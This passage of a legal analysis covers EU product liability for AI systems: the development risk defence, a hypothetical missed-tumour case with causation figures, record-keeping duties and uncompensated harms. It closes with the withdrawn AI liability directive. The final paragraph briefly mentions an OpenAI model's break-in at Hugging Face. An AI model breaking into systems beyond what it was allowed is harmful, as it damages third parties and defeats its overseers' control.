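With AI, it is harder to decide how specific the knowledge must be to rule out the defence. If the general knowledge that neural networks sometimes fail on unusual inputs were enough, no AI provider could ever use the defence. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the test as specific to the product and the defect in question, which seems right. But a provider would have to show that even thorough testing would have missed the particular weakness, and a limited test budget is no excuse.

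### A tumour on an older scanner

Suppose the maker of the chest-scan software in the earlier example retrains it, and it still misses 70 of every 1,000 tumours on older scanners. The maker decides against spending €5 million on extra training scans that would cut the misses to 50. It records its reasons, accepts the risk and warns hospitals in the manual. The software then misses a patient's tumour on an older scanner, and so does the radiologist. A year later the patient needs much more severe treatment and sues the maker.

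The development risk defence fails because the maker documented the weakness and its size in its own file. The trend in the courts is also against arguing that nobody could have known the product would miss this particular tumour. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in a 1995 case about a mineral water bottle with an undetected crack, which exploded and injured a child. The English High Court did the same in 2001 for blood infected with hepatitis C. In both cases the general danger was known, even though no test could find it in the individual item. However, a court in Amsterdam had accepted the defence in 1999 for blood infected with HIV.

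A maker that loses this defence can still win the case, because the patient has to show that the software was defective. The patient can point out that the software is meant to find tumours and does so much less reliably on some scanners. The maker can answer that no software or radiologist finds every tumour, and that patients are better off with the software than without it. A better rival product does not by itself make the software defective.

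The warning in the manual gives the maker only a weak defence. Under the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because defectiveness depends on the safety the public is entitled to expect. The patient also never saw the manual. Under Article 13, the maker owes the patient full compensation even if the radiologist's mistake contributed to the harm, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. A provider that relies on human oversight when it accepts a risk therefore remains liable if the oversight fails.

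Causation depends on what the court thinks the software should have achieved. The table is based on the assumptions that better software would find every tumour the present version finds, and that the radiologist would have acted on a mark.

| Safety the public may expect on older scanners | Misses per 1,000 tumours | Chance that the defect caused this missed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks every tumour | 0 | 100 per cent |
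| It works as well as on newer scanners | 20 | 71 per cent |
| It works as well as it would have with the extra training scans | 50 | 29 per cent |

If the court finds a defect, it presumes that the defect caused the damage where the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, as it is here. The maker would then have to rebut the presumption. It has a fair chance of doing so in the case shown in the last row, because 50 of the 70 missed tumours would have gone unmarked even without the defect.

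### Whether careful records help the provider

The file clearly hurts the maker in one respect, because it shows a judge that the company knew of a feasible improvement and decided that €5 million was too much to spend on it. The patient can use the file in a second claim, since the directive leaves fault-based claims under national law untouched. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise engineers to write less down.

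But recording less in the file would not have preserved the development risk defence, because the legal standard is objective and any competent testing would reveal a 7 per cent miss rate. An incomplete file may also breach the AI Act, and the patient could use the gap to argue that the maker never properly managed the risk.

Good records also help the maker defend itself. The figures for the last row of the table come from the maker's own tests, so without the file it could not rebut the presumption. If a defect really was unknown, the maker must prove that it was undiscoverable, and dated tests and literature searches are the best evidence of that.

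The AI Act requires providers to keep their records on a system for ten years, which matches the Product Liability Directive's usual limit on claims. But if an injury takes a long time to appear, the injured person has up to 25 years from the product's launch to claim. A provider that deletes its records after ten years may have to defend a claim without them.

On balance, the file helps a provider with sound reasons for accepting a risk and mainly hurts one with poor reasons. A provider that would be embarrassed to show a judge its reasons should reconsider accepting the risk before it edits the file.

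### Harms without compensation

Article 6 contains a closed list of damage: death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes; and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim. The list does not include discrimination or purely financial loss.

| Harm from a defective system | Compensation under the directive? |
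|---|---|
| Emergency-call software misses a cardiac arrest and the caller's husband dies | Yes |
| A false accusation of cheating causes a student a medically recognised anxiety disorder | Yes |
| A hiring tool leaves an applicant off the shortlist because of ethnic origin | No |
| Credit-scoring software wrongly refuses a newcomer a loan | No |
| A hospital loses income because software fails | No |

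The directive therefore covers only part of what Article 9 of the AI Act protects. The rejected applicant can sue the employer under equality law, which eases the burden of proof, and may also have claims under data protection or national law. But the provider, which knows most about the tool and may have accepted the bias in writing, faces no claim under the directive unless the bias also causes an injury or another listed harm.

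Model providers face an uncertain risk of liability. If criminals use a language model to attack a hospital and a patient dies, the criminals' part in the death does not reduce the provider's liability. But the patient's family would have to show that a model which answers 20 disguised requests a year is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that one of those answers contributed to the attack. Breaching the Code of Practice would not create a presumption of defect, because the Code is voluntary, but breaching Article 55 might if a court regards that article as a product safety requirement.

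### The withdrawn AI liability directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability, which would have eased fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and presumed, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The proposal covered more than injury and property damage, so it could have helped the rejected job applicant. In claims against a provider, courts would also have considered the results of the provider's risk management under Article 9.

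The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament argued over it again in October 2026. Socialist and Green members want to bring back liability rules for AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

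But the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation. A better argument for waiting is that courts have not yet tested the new product liability rules, which may cover most serious injuries. They do not cover the incidents that revived the debate, however. Hugging Face, the victim of the OpenAI model's break-in, is a company and cannot claim under the directive. OpenAI could probably also have relied on the exemption for products that a manufacturer has not yet placed on the market or put into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.
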